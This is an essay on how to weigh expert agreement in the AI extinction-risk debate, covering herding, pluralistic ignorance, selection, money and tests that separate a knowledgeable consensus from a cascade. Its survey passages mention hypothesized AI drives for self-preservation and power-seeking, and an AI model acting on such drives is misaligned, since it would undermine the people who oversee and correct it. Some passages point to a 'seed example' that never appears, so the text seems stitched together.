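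One of his readers described trying to raise large-scale risks with colleagues at a big technology company's AI lab. Mentioning AGI safety, even over lunch, was a faux pas because it distracted people, implied that their work was harmful, and marked the speaker as a member of an unpopular online crowd. The reader thought that engineers learn which ethical problems are their responsibility mostly from social approval and disapproval, so good arguments have little effect on them.

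Researchers who keep quiet about AI risk at lunch are protecting their reputations, not deferring. But newcomers who notice only their silence may conclude, as Krueger did, that everyone has a good reason for it.

Yudkowsky has used a 1968 experiment to explain how this could happen. The psychologists Darley and Latané piped smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. If people in groups of three had been as likely to report it, someone would have done so in 98% of the groups. In fact, someone reported it in three of the eight groups. Each person may have hidden their alarm and taken the others' calm as a sign that all was well. A fire alarm is supposed to make fear respectable for everyone at once, and Yudkowsky expects that no event in AI will ever do this.

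Grace agrees that the fear of looking scared makes people slow to respond to danger, but doubts that they are waiting for an alarm, noting that people often sit through real fire alarms too. She thinks that more often, evidence accumulates, a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking first, and the subject gradually becomes acceptable. The groups of strangers in the experiment included only 24 people in total, none with expertise in judging smoke, so the experiment shows how AI researchers could behave but is not evidence that they have behaved that way.

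Some evidence suggests that people in AI hide their fears. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post in which Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In it, Coxon accuses executives and senior researchers of softening their language in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. The Center for AI Safety said it published the one-sentence statement in 2023 because such concerns were difficult to voice. The people they describe are believers, but their caution also affects dismissers by making worry look rarer than it is. According to AI Impacts, people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is concerned about extinction, which the survey showed to be false.

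A proper test for pluralistic ignorance would ask researchers what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team reports doing this. Nearly all the people who describe a culture of silence also believe in AI risk, so they have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that their colleagues heard the argument and found it weak.

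### How well researchers know the arguments

Krueger's claim that many researchers don't know the case for concern is easier to check. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people. But every average Field gives for their opinions is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

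Field asked experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well and 63% had either never heard of it or *only* heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is higher if anyone in the 63% had. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%.

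Knowing a term is also a poor test of knowing the idea. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. That is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, so at least 14% of respondents must have accepted roughly the right idea without being familiar with its name. The experts also had gaps in their own subject, since about 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a technique taught in standard machine learning courses.

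The people who knew the safety terms were more worried, as this comparison shows:

| Statement | Agreement among those who knew the term | Agreement among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI (term: scalable oversight) | 15% | 41% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals (term: instrumental convergence) | 29% | 41% |

Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was a modest −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The seven or so safety researchers, who knew the terms and were worried, must have produced part of this correlation.

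Dismissing the risk could also be the cause of the unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger far-fetched don't read about it. Few astronomers could define the technical terms of astrology, but nobody infers that they reject it because other astronomers do. A researcher who has never opened Bostrom's book may have rejected the risk because a supervisor sneered at it, which would be deference, or because ten years of training neural networks left an impression that such systems have no goals, which would not. In either case, unfamiliarity with the arguments does show that the researcher hasn't checked the believers' case, which makes the rejection weaker evidence against it.

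Field also ran an experiment in which participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: one by Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but opinions shifted only slightly toward concern, and Field could not distinguish the shift from chance. A clearer shift would be expected if dismissers were unworried only because they had never heard the arguments, and might be expected if they simply followed eminent people like Russell.

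That is weak evidence against both explanations. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a fairly large effect. One short passage is also unlikely to change a view that somebody has held for years. A researcher who defers to colleagues rather than to Russell would not have changed their mind either.

Interviews come closer to showing how researchers reason. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. Field read 42 of the transcripts and turned the most common objections into the nine statements. The interviewees could give reasons when asked, but they may have formed their opinions before they had those reasons. Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by other machine learning researchers.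 This could be loyalty to their own group, or a sensible way for busy people to choose what to read.

Some doubters have looked into the case for AI risk. One reader of Bensinger's essay, who worked in automated trading, found the arguments weak and suspected that effective altruists accept them mainly because people who find the arguments convincing are the ones who join the discussion. Another had gone through most of the introductions Bensinger recommended and still complained that there were too many assumptions to judge whether the conclusion followed. By Goldman's standard, doubts like these count as evidence in their own right. But two readers of one essay can't show how common such checking is among doubters.

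### What dismissers can say in reply

A dismisser can answer that researchers are unworried because they know the systems. They have watched impressive demonstrations fail outside the lab, and several of Field's respondents criticized the warnings on technical grounds. One had read that AI would soon reach human level because it had improved steadily so far, and objected that, by the same reasoning, the transistors in computer chips would eventually become smaller than physics allows.

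Experience of this kind supports caution better than dismissal. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it than outsiders are. If so, working closely with AI counts equally against certainty that it is safe and certainty that it will lead to disaster. Researchers who work with the same systems will also tend to make the same mistakes about them, even if they never talk to each other.

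Dismissers offer different reasons, which is some evidence that their views don't come from a single source. Ng's objection is about timing, while Etzioni argues that being intelligent does not give a system a will of its own. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects the dangers to develop slowly enough for people to change course. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that attention to a rogue superintelligence could do harm by distracting regulators and researchers from mass surveillance and disinformation. In a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 76% of 475 AAAI members thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A person could reject any one of these arguments and still accept the others.

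Field found that those who thought future AIs would be mere tools also tended to think that people could switch them off and that others overstate the risk. These views might go together because they all follow from one well-considered picture of what AI is, or because people pick up the whole set from those around them, as they often do with political opinions.

Grace and colleagues found that researchers distinguished between claims about AI more than a simple herd would. They asked researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, such as being hard to predict or control. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except taking actions to gain power, which is a central step in one of the main arguments that AI could cause extinction. Researchers who think this trait is less likely than the others may disagree with believers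 about that step, rather than rejecting everything that sounds like a warning.

Finally, dismissers can point to past forecasts that failed. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that academics at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, disliked speculating about the future of AI. They remembered the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much, and they had learned to value rigorous results over predictions. It is reasonable to discount forecasts because similar ones failed, and doing so doesn't require deferring to anyone. But this argument has become less persuasive as AI has gained the predicted abilities. The same researcher finds that AI experts now struggle to name a task they are sure AI won't manage soon.

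Few younger researchers can remember an AI winter. The academics in Field's survey had a median of about five years' experience in machine learning, so a typical one started years after the deep learning boom began in 2012. If they share their elders' suspicion of grand predictions, they must have got it from a teacher, a colleague or a book. Some will have studied the failed forecasts and judged how closely today's resemble them, while others will only have learned that serious people don't talk about such predictions.

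## Whether the two cases are alike

Some believers defer to others and so do some dismissers, and nobody has measured which group does it more. An outsider might call this a draw and ignore the numbers on both sides. Written out in steps, that reasoning is an argument from symmetry:

1. If people in a group agree because they defer to a few leaders, their agreement adds little to what those leaders know.
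2. Believers agree because they defer to a few leaders.
3. Dismissers agree because they defer to a few leaders.
4. So neither group's agreement adds much to what its leaders know.
5. So the size of either group should not move an outsider much.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise needs its own evidence. Proof that believers follow Yudkowsky would not show that any dismisser follows LeCun. The existing evidence is also too weak to establish either premise, since most of the evidence about believers concerns timelines and strategy, and much of the evidence about dismissers comes from believers. It shows only that some people in each group defer to others. This supports a milder conclusion, that the number of people who hold each view should count for less as evidence, though how much less is unknown and may differ between the groups.

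Even the full argument does not show whether the leaders' own reasons are good. The strength of Russell's point about badly chosen objectives does not depend on how many followers Russell has, and the same is true of Etzioni's point that intelligence does not bring autonomy. An outsider who accepts all five steps no longer needs to compare the two crowds, but still has to compare the arguments of perhaps a dozen people.

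### Equal curiosity about both sides

The idea of examining both groups in the same way has a history in the sociology of science. In the 1970s the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor objected to how historians and philosophers explained scientists' beliefs. They explained true or rational beliefs by the reasons for them, but looked for politics, religion or money behind false or irrational ones. The philosopher Imre Lakatos even divided the history of science into an "internal" part, which reason explains, and an "external" part, which needs psychology and sociology.

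Many people in the AI dispute credit their own side's view to knowledge or reasoning and the other side's to social ties or financial interest. A dismisser may say that machine learning researchers are calm because they understand the systems, while believers are frightened because they live together. Believers may say that dismissers are calm because they own stock, and that safety researchers are frightened because they have read the arguments.

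Shahryari (2021) explains in *A Tension in the Strong Program* that Bloor wanted sociologists to look for the causes of beliefs, study true and false beliefs alike, explain both by the same kinds of cause, and accept the same treatment of sociology itself. An investigator following Bloor's rule would ask whether believers and dismissers both defer to others, but could find different answers for each group, because beliefs explained by the same kinds of cause need not have the same causes.

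The rule also does not make the two views equally good. In Briatte (2007), *Interview with David Bloor*, Bloor complains that when he calls for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, critics think he is claiming they have "equal validity".

Bloor also argued that reasons are themselves social, because a community decides what counts as good evidence. Shahryari points out that this undermines Bloor's original complaint. If reasons are social causes, historians who explain true beliefs by reasons and false ones by politics are already using one kind of cause. An outsider can avoid the problem by borrowing only the rule about curiosity, which keeps the difference between checking an argument and repeating it. That difference matters too much here to give up.

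### What the origin of a belief can show

Logic textbooks warn against the "genetic fallacy" of judging a belief by where it came from. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) shows that this warning is too broad. If someone answers yes-or-no questions by shaking a magic eight-ball, their answers are unfounded, but about half of them will still be right. A critic can conclude from a belief's origin that it is *false* only if the source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. Proving that every believer in AI risk copied Yudkowsky would therefore not show that AI is safe.

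But anyone who cites a crowd's beliefs as evidence has already raised the question of where those beliefs came from. Someone who argues that "thousands of researchers are unworried, so the risk must be small" assumes that the best explanation for their calm is that they have looked and found little to fear. Klement argues that a critic may answer such an argument with a better explanation of the belief, which defeats the argument without refuting its conclusion. In his example, an onlooker sees a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and reasonably infers that he will buy something. The inference fails once the onlooker notices the man's ski mask and pistol. In the same way, an inference from a crowd's agreement can fail once we learn that its members copied one another.

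Yudkowsky wrote about judging beliefs by their origins long before most of today's believers took up AI risk. In the essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, he recalls that the chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, which stopped mattering once experiments confirmed it. He thinks the source of an idea does matter when the evidence is less clear. But he advises readers to give technical arguments priority, and to be suspicious of attacks on the origins of beliefs they already dislike. That advice applies equally to believers and dismissers who explain away each other's views.

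Answering "you too" does not clear a believer accused of herding, because one group's fault does not excuse the other's, but the answer can still be relevant. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, argues that some charges of hypocrisy are fair challenges to a speaker's authority, because they cast doubt on the speaker's sincerity or competence. A critic who notices deference only among opponents may be poor at detecting it, so outsiders have less reason to trust that critic's judgment of who defers.

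### An influence found on both sides

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

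Vavova (2016) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that such a discovery shouldn't always shake someone's confidence, since accidents of upbringing affect nearly everything people believe. In her view, people should become less confident to the extent that they have *good independent reason* to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

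She imagines an experiment in which participants read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. They then learn that half of them, chosen without their knowledge, saw hidden cues that made them misread the data. A participant cannot reply, "Pet therapy does work, so luckily I wasn't in that half," because that answer relies on the judgment now in doubt. The experimenter, who has no particular reason to think she saw the cues herself, can keep believing what the data suggest.

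Vavova rejects a stricter rule that would require people to prove their own reliability before keeping a belief, since nobody could satisfy it. So believers and dismissers need not change their views merely because friends might have swayed them, but they do need to worry when they learn that this is likely.

In her view, Cohen had reason to worry because he thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well, and at least one of them must have been misleading its students. He would have had less reason to worry if he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic and its students therefore more likely to fall under what she calls a guru effect.

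Suppose a researcher in a computer vision lab thinks AI risk is nonsense, but would probably have come to believe in it if she had joined a safety group at Berkeley instead. If she has no independent reason to trust the lab more than the safety group, she is in Cohen's position, and so is her counterpart at Berkeley. The claim that people at Berkeley believe absurd things doesn't give her such a reason. She could point to their revered founder or their shared social life, since Vavova allows that a guru might have more power in a small, concentrated community. Her counterpart could answer that at some AI labs nobody can mention the risk over lunch without embarrassment. Both are the right kind of reason, but an outsider would have to find out which influence distorts judgment more.

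### Critics who cannot see their own bias

People are poorly placed to settle that question about themselves. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines four ways of concluding that an opponent is biased:

- **The opponent is capable and informed, but wrong, so bias must be the cause.** This would let anyone dismiss anybody, including people who know far more.
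- **The evidence is so overwhelming that only bias could explain the opponent's view.** This works against people who think the earth is flat, but few disputes are so clear.
- **Something that tends to bias people applies to this opponent.** At a school music contest, a listener can discount a father's praise for his own son. But the father might also be a professional judge with training in how to avoid favoritism, so the listener has to look for such correctives as well.
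- **One of us must be biased, and it isn't me.** Ballantyne thinks people are rarely entitled to this.

People could use the last two most often, but both are subject to the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. People look for bias in others by watching their behavior, but look for it in themselves by examining their own thoughts, which doesn't reveal most biases. People also rate themselves too generously. In one study, 94% of college teachers said their work was above average.

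Ballantyne compares a thinker who knows about the blind spot to a pilot who knows that thin air can impair judgment without the pilot noticing. The pilot can't rely on feeling clear-headed and needs an oxygen meter. Thinkers have no such meter for bias, and even trained psychologists find it hard to correct for their own biases.

He also warns that people may share the bias they attribute to their opponents, in which case the accusation discredits both sides. "They believe it because their friends do" is clearly an accusation of this kind. He concludes that people can explain away disagreement less often than they would like, and should hold many controversial views with less confidence. A believer's or dismisser's opinion about which side follows the herd is therefore weak evidence for an outsider.

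### Burden of proof

Defenders of either side can still argue that the two groups differ in a way that makes equal treatment unfair. Dismissers can say that the more surprising claim needs better evidence, that AI has never wiped anyone out, and that nobody has to study every prophecy of doom before getting on with work. On this view, a researcher who goes along with unworried colleagues is keeping to a sensible default, while a believer who goes along with Yudkowsky has abandoned that default without good reason.

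Believers reply that whoever builds a dangerous machine has to show that it is safe. In 2001 Yudkowsky gave the example of a toll bridge. Cautious planners should assume half the expected traffic when they estimate its revenue, but ten times the expected traffic when they decide how strong to make it. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* adds that disagreement among experts is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies grow their systems without understanding how they work inside, and the page compares the companies to physicists who have found a way to grow larger and larger bombs while still arguing about the basics.

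These arguments are about where to start and how to act when evidence is poor. They don't affect how much evidence a follower's agreement provides. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched will already have started from a low probability. If they then discount believers' testimony because the claim is far-fetched, they count the same doubt twice. Unlike people who are unconvinced either way, dismissers also claim that the risk is negligible or can wait, and that claim needs support like any other.

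### Relevant expertise

Dismissers can also point out that machine learning researchers know how AI systems work, while Bostrom, for instance, is a philosopher. Even opinions partly taken from others are worth more when they come from people who know the subject. Believers can answer that the dispute is about systems far more capable than today's, and that safety researchers have spent the most time thinking about those.

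*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on how much weight to give the views of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, partly supports both arguments. The three have each worked in the field for 30 to 40 years. They kept working on neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the method was making little progress, and turned out to be right. But the essay argues that they chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, which is probably not why the networks succeeded. Like almost everyone else, they also failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before the essay appeared.

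Its author concludes that the opinions of the three deserve more weight than most people's, but that nobody is an expert on the future of AI the way climatologists are on the rate of warming. A friend of the author was unconvinced by the case for AI risk until Hinton endorsed it. The author finds this understandable but thinks the friend changed his mind too much.

The three men disagree, so their expertise can't settle the dispute. Expert opinion in the wider field doesn't clearly favor dismissers either, because most machine learning researchers don't rule out the risk. Differences in expertise do justify giving less weight to people in either camp who know little about AI.

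### Selection

People who worry about AI are drawn to safety work, and people who are excited by it are drawn to building it. Ballantyne notes that a juror may discount even an honest expert witness because a lawyer chose the witness to support one side. The views of both AI groups call for similar caution because their members selected themselves.

Suppose 1,000 people read the case for AI risk, and 100 of them find it convincing and go into AI safety. A visitor to their conference meets 100 experts who all agree. But they would all agree whether the case was good or bad, because only people who were convinced entered the field. The visitor would learn more from knowing that 100 out of 1,000 readers were convinced, but the other 900 aren't at the conference.

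Machine learning selects less for beliefs about AI risk than the safety field does. Someone who enjoys programming and mathematics can join with any opinion about extinction, although people who find AI terrifying may stay away or leave. This filter seems weak, since so many researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave catastrophe a substantial chance. A broad survey of machine learning researchers is therefore better evidence than a poll at a safety conference.

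That difference between the two fields is real, but it doesn't help dismissers much. The advantage belongs to machine learning researchers as a whole, who are not generally dismissive. Citing the agreement of only the unworried researchers involves the same selection as citing agreement at the safety conference, since both camps consist, by definition, of people who agree.

### Money and careers

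Far more money depends on building AI than on studying its dangers, and a researcher with stock options in an AI company has an obvious reason to think the work harmless. Ballantyne thinks people can reasonably discount scientists whom the oil industry pays to question climate change, and some believers in AI risk would discount AI companies' employees for the same reason. But many safety researchers depend on a small group of donors who think the risk is serious. The total amount of money on each side matters less than what each person stands to lose, and a researcher who lives on a safety grant may find it as hard to change their mind about the danger as an engineer at an AI company would.

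Some people speak against their own interests, such as a researcher who resigns from a well-paid job at an AI company to warn about extinction. Klement considers a politician who takes a stand on gun control that costs her campaign contributions. He says her courage is admirable but doesn't make her position correct. Similarly, the researcher's resignation removes one reason to doubt the warning, but it isn't evidence of what AI will do.

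Money can also produce agreement even when nobody defers to anyone else. A thousand engineers with shares in AI companies might each think the question through alone and still lean toward the answer that suits them. Their errors would be correlated, just as if they had copied one another. Financial interest is therefore a reason to discount the views of both groups, and probably a stronger reason to discount dismissers who work in the industry than dismissers at universities.

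### Rejecting a claim and never considering it

Nobody can believe in AI risk without having heard of it, but people can be unworried because they have never thought about it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 unworried researchers, 600 have never thought about extinction, 300 have picked up their colleagues' attitude, and 100 have studied the arguments and found them weak. A newspaper might report that 1,000 experts see no danger, although only 100 have studied the arguments. The 600 are neither herding nor dismissing the risk, because they have no view. Leaving them out reduces the number of dismissers to 400, before any discount for the 300 who deferred to their colleagues.

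A dismisser can reply that the silence of these 600 researchers is evidence against the danger. If the danger were plain from the way AI systems behave, people who work with them every day should have noticed it without reading Bostrom. This is a fair argument against a danger that is already visible, but it is much weaker against the one most believers describe, which would come from systems more capable than any these researchers have used.

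Believers may have heard the argument without testing it. Someone who read *Superintelligence* in a weekend and was frightened may have checked no more of it than the 600 did. Still, the two groups differ, and that difference reduces the number of unworried researchers whose opinion an outsider should count.

### How discounting one side changes the answer

None of these differences clearly shows that either group isn't following the herd, and nobody has measured how large they are. An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose an outsider has weighed the leaders' arguments and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. She then considers the two crowds of followers. If she takes them at face value, the believers' agreement multiplies the odds by 10 and the dismissers' agreement divides them by 10. A factor of 1 would mean that a crowd's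 agreement adds no evidence.

| How she treats the followers | Believers' factor | Dismissers' factor | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both at face value | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Discounts both heavily | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Ignores both | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Ignores only the believers | 1 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Ignores only the dismissers | 10 | 1 | 53% |

When she treats the two crowds alike, their opinions cancel out and her estimate stays at 10%. If she applies the charge of herding only to believers, her estimate falls to about 1%, and if she applies it only to dismissers, her estimate rises to more than 50%. A legislator who has heard just one of these accusations could change a major decision because of it, without learning anything about AI.

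Treating the two crowds equally looks neutral here only because they began with equal weight. Suppose the believers' agreement multiplies her odds by 4 and the dismissers' divides them by 20, perhaps because there are more dismissers. Taking both crowds at face value lowers her estimate from 10% to 2.2%. If she then decides that all the followers on both sides are only repeating others, her estimate returns to 10%. Applying the same discount to everyone has more than quadrupled her estimate, because the dismissers' agreement had carried more weight.

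Halving the effective number of opinions in each group is a milder discount and has a smaller effect. Each independent opinion multiplies the odds, so halving the number replaces a group's factor with its square root. The factors of 4 and 20 become 2 and about 4.5, and her estimate becomes 4.7%.

The more she discounts both crowds, the more her answer depends on the 10% she started with. Someone who started at 1% or 50% would likewise end near where they started. She therefore needs good evidence about the risk itself to support her starting point. She can't take that starting point from a survey of researchers, because she would then be counting the crowd she had decided to ignore.

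### Four possible verdicts

Real groups probably lie somewhere between pure herding and full independence, but the four extreme cases show what an outsider would have to do.

Both groups are in cascades, so an outsider should ignore how many people are on each side and examine the leaders' reasons and experiments with AI systems. She should also be wary of sudden swings in opinion. If thousands of researchers became worried in a single month, they might all be reacting to one new piece of evidence, which she could examine for herself.

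**If only the believers follow the herd**, the dismissers' agreement counts as real evidence, and in the example with equal crowds her estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls to 1.1%, or about 1 in 90. Critics of AI safety usually have this case in mind. But few governments would ignore a risk that large, and the believers' leaders could still be right.

If only the dismissers follow the herd, anyone who was reassured because most experts seemed calm should give up that reassurance. In the example, the chance of catastrophe rises to 53%. The dismissers' leaders would still deserve a hearing for their arguments, but their views would count as those of a few people rather than of the whole field.

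**If neither group is in a cascade** and the two are the same size, the estimate is 10%, as it was when both were in cascades, but now there is much real evidence on each side. Two groups that have both looked carefully and still disagree must have seen different evidence or weigh the same evidence differently. The outsider would learn most by finding the step in the argument where they disagree. She should also pay close attention to people who change sides, because each of them would probably have found their own reason.

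## What would tell a consensus from a cascade

To choose among these verdicts, an outsider has to learn how each group came to agree. Philosophers of science have studied this problem in other fields, because governments and courts often rely on scientists' agreement when they can't check the science themselves.

### Agreement that indicates knowledge

In 2003 the philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a group's agreement when nobody forced the members to agree, the group is large, and its members have nothing else in common that would explain the agreement. Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt fails the first condition, because dissenters risked the Gulag. Tucker compares a varied group to a controlled experiment. If patients who differ in every other way all recover after taking a drug, the drug probably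 cured them. Vridar's *how to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025) quotes Tucker's reason for distrusting small groups, which "can never be sufficiently heterogeneous to exclude hidden biases".

One objection is that different biases can push different people toward the same mistake. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) develops this point from the work of another philosopher, Miriam Solomon. For example, for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent researcher had published what looked like a refutation of the rival theory, which blamed bacteria. Physiologists doubted that bacteria could live in the acidic stomach. Drug companies sold antacids that patients had to keep taking, so they had little reason to support a theory that implied one course of antibiotics could cure ulcers. In 1984 Barry Marshall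 infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to show that the consensus was wrong.

Tucker considers such coincidences very unlikely in a group with many different biases. Miller replies that this is true only of complete agreement. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a view, for whatever reason, the chance that all 100 accept it is less than 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Tucker counts only complete agreement as a consensus, but by that standard scientists have no consensus that HIV causes AIDS, since a few deny it.

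Miller sets three conditions of his own. The group's members must share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their main terms. Different kinds of evidence must appear to support the view, and the group must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. The group must also be socially diverse in ways that bear on the question. In Miller's imagined example, many kinds of study find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The evidence still seems to fit together, yet the funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

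In a later survey of the debate, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports an objection by Jacob Stegenga, who thinks diversity is useful but not necessary because stricter methods of weighing evidence could do the same job. Stegenga also thinks too much diversity makes it harder to hold everyone to one standard. Miller's conditions are also hard for outsiders to apply, since they can find out who funds a group but may be unable to tell whether its evidence fits together.

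Neither set of conditions reliably detects a cascade. The growers in the seed example ordered freely, and there could be thousands of them, of every age, nationality and political opinion, but their agreement would still rest on two tests. Tucker could answer that the growers do have something in common, because they all saw the first two orders, but an outsider who checked only for force, numbers and variety would miss that. Detecting a cascade requires evidence of how the agreement came about, and six tests can provide some of that evidence.

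### Tracing claims to their sources

The most direct test is to trace people's stated reasons or citations back to the original evidence. If the group has looked into the matter, these should lead to several separate pieces of evidence, and members should be able to explain why they reject contrary findings. In a cascade, most lead back to a few people, through many others who added nothing.

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Greenberg traced one medical claim in this way. Beta amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many specialists believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibers also produce this protein and are injured by it. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they made about it, then compared ten papers that reported original data.

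| | For the claim | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with original data | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the 214 citations to those papers | 94% | 6% |
| Citations in all 242 papers | 636 | 21 |
| Chains of citations | 220,553 | 28 |

The other 18 citations were neutral. There are so many chains because each route from one paper to another through the papers between them counts separately. About 95% of the chains passed through four review articles that came from a single research group and contained no original data on the claim.

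The four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the neglected papers, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands. Two more of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so authors were neglecting unwelcome results and not just rivals' work.

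Some claims also grew stronger as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim even though it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients.

Greenberg then simulated a network in which every paper that supported the claim also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities, by a measure similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages.

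Greenberg thinks the belief may have been an information cascade, since many authors probably never heard of the contrary data. Reputation and money may also have contributed, because journals prefer positive results, and eight of the nine grant proposals that Greenberg obtained contained similar distortions. Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true. Specialists were still debating whether inflammation or degeneration came first in 2015, when Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues subtitled a paper on the disease "the inflammatory egg comes before the degenerative chicken".

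Tracing claims to their source can mislead when a single source is excellent. If only one telescope can see a certain star, every true statement about that star leads back to it. Authors may also cite a famous work out of courtesy, or to attack it. Miller describes a computer method for detecting consensus from clusters of citations. The method assumes most citations express agreement, but critics found different clusters when they separated friendly citations from hostile ones.

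### Outsiders who reach the same view

People who reach a view without having met the group or read its leaders can't be following the group. Suppose the growers in the next valley can't see the row's orders. About two in three of them will order the better seed. If the row is in a cascade on the worse seed, most growers in the next valley will order the other one.

Agreement from outsiders is most valuable when they used different methods. In Miller's example, a pattern that appears under several types of microscope is unlikely to be a fault of one instrument. For the same reason, a finding about AI would be more convincing if people with different training had reached it using different methods.

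It is hard to find outsiders who know enough to judge the view but haven't already heard it. Few people outside physics would arrive at relativity on their own, but that doesn't make physicists a herd. Outsiders can also share the group's mistakes. For example, researchers in separate hospitals might all have learned that nothing lives in stomach acid. And outsiders may reach the same conclusion for reasons that contradict the group's, in which case at least one set of reasons must be wrong.

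### Private opinions and guesses about colleagues

In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They hid their serious disagreement about how much radiation was safe. According to research by John Beatty that Miller cites, they feared that physicists would take over the subject if they disagreed openly, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. A confidential survey might have exposed the disagreement.

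The same survey would miss a pure cascade, because people in a cascade sincerely hold the view they express. To detect one, it would also have to ask what people would think if they set aside everyone else's opinions. In an informed consensus, these independent impressions should be nearly as uniform as people's final opinions, while in a cascade they should vary much more. It should also ask what people think their colleagues believe, which would reveal any pluralistic ignorance. Accurate guesses would be little evidence against a cascade, because people in one can usually see what everyone else has chosen.

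People's reports of their independent impressions are not very reliable, however. Someone who has shared an office with unworried colleagues for ten years may not know what they would think if they had worked alone, and may sincerely report their colleagues' opinion as their own.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy propose correcting a mistaken majority by choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted. One of their example questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

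Suppose that 65 out of 100 people say yes and, on average, expect 80% of the group to say the same. The other 35 know about Harrisburg. They also know that many people don't, so they expect 75% to say yes. The results would be:

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 78% | 65% |
| No | 22% | 35% |

"No" gets fewer votes but is more popular than people expected, so the method picks it, correctly.

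To see why this works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would if it were not. Anyone who is not certain of the answer will predict that between 65% and 90% will say yes. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the true share is 65%, so the average prediction is too high and "no" gets more votes than predicted. If it is the capital, the true share is 90%, so the average prediction is too low and "yes" gets more votes than predicted. The right answer is surprisingly popular in both cases, even though most people get it wrong in the first.

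The method depends on people having a fair idea of how opinion would differ if the truth were different. It can fail when their guesses are wrong for reasons unrelated to the truth. Suppose that 40% of a department privately doubt a theory, but nobody mentions it and the average guess is that 10% do. Doubt is then surprisingly popular, and would be whether the theory was true or false. *Pluralistic ignorance can therefore make a hidden opinion look like hidden knowledge.*

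The method can also fail when a small group holds a strange belief. If 3% of people think the earth is flat and everyone else guesses that only 1% do, the flat earth counts as surprisingly popular. And the method can't produce knowledge that nobody has. Researchers can check its answers about state capitals, but they have no answer key for the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

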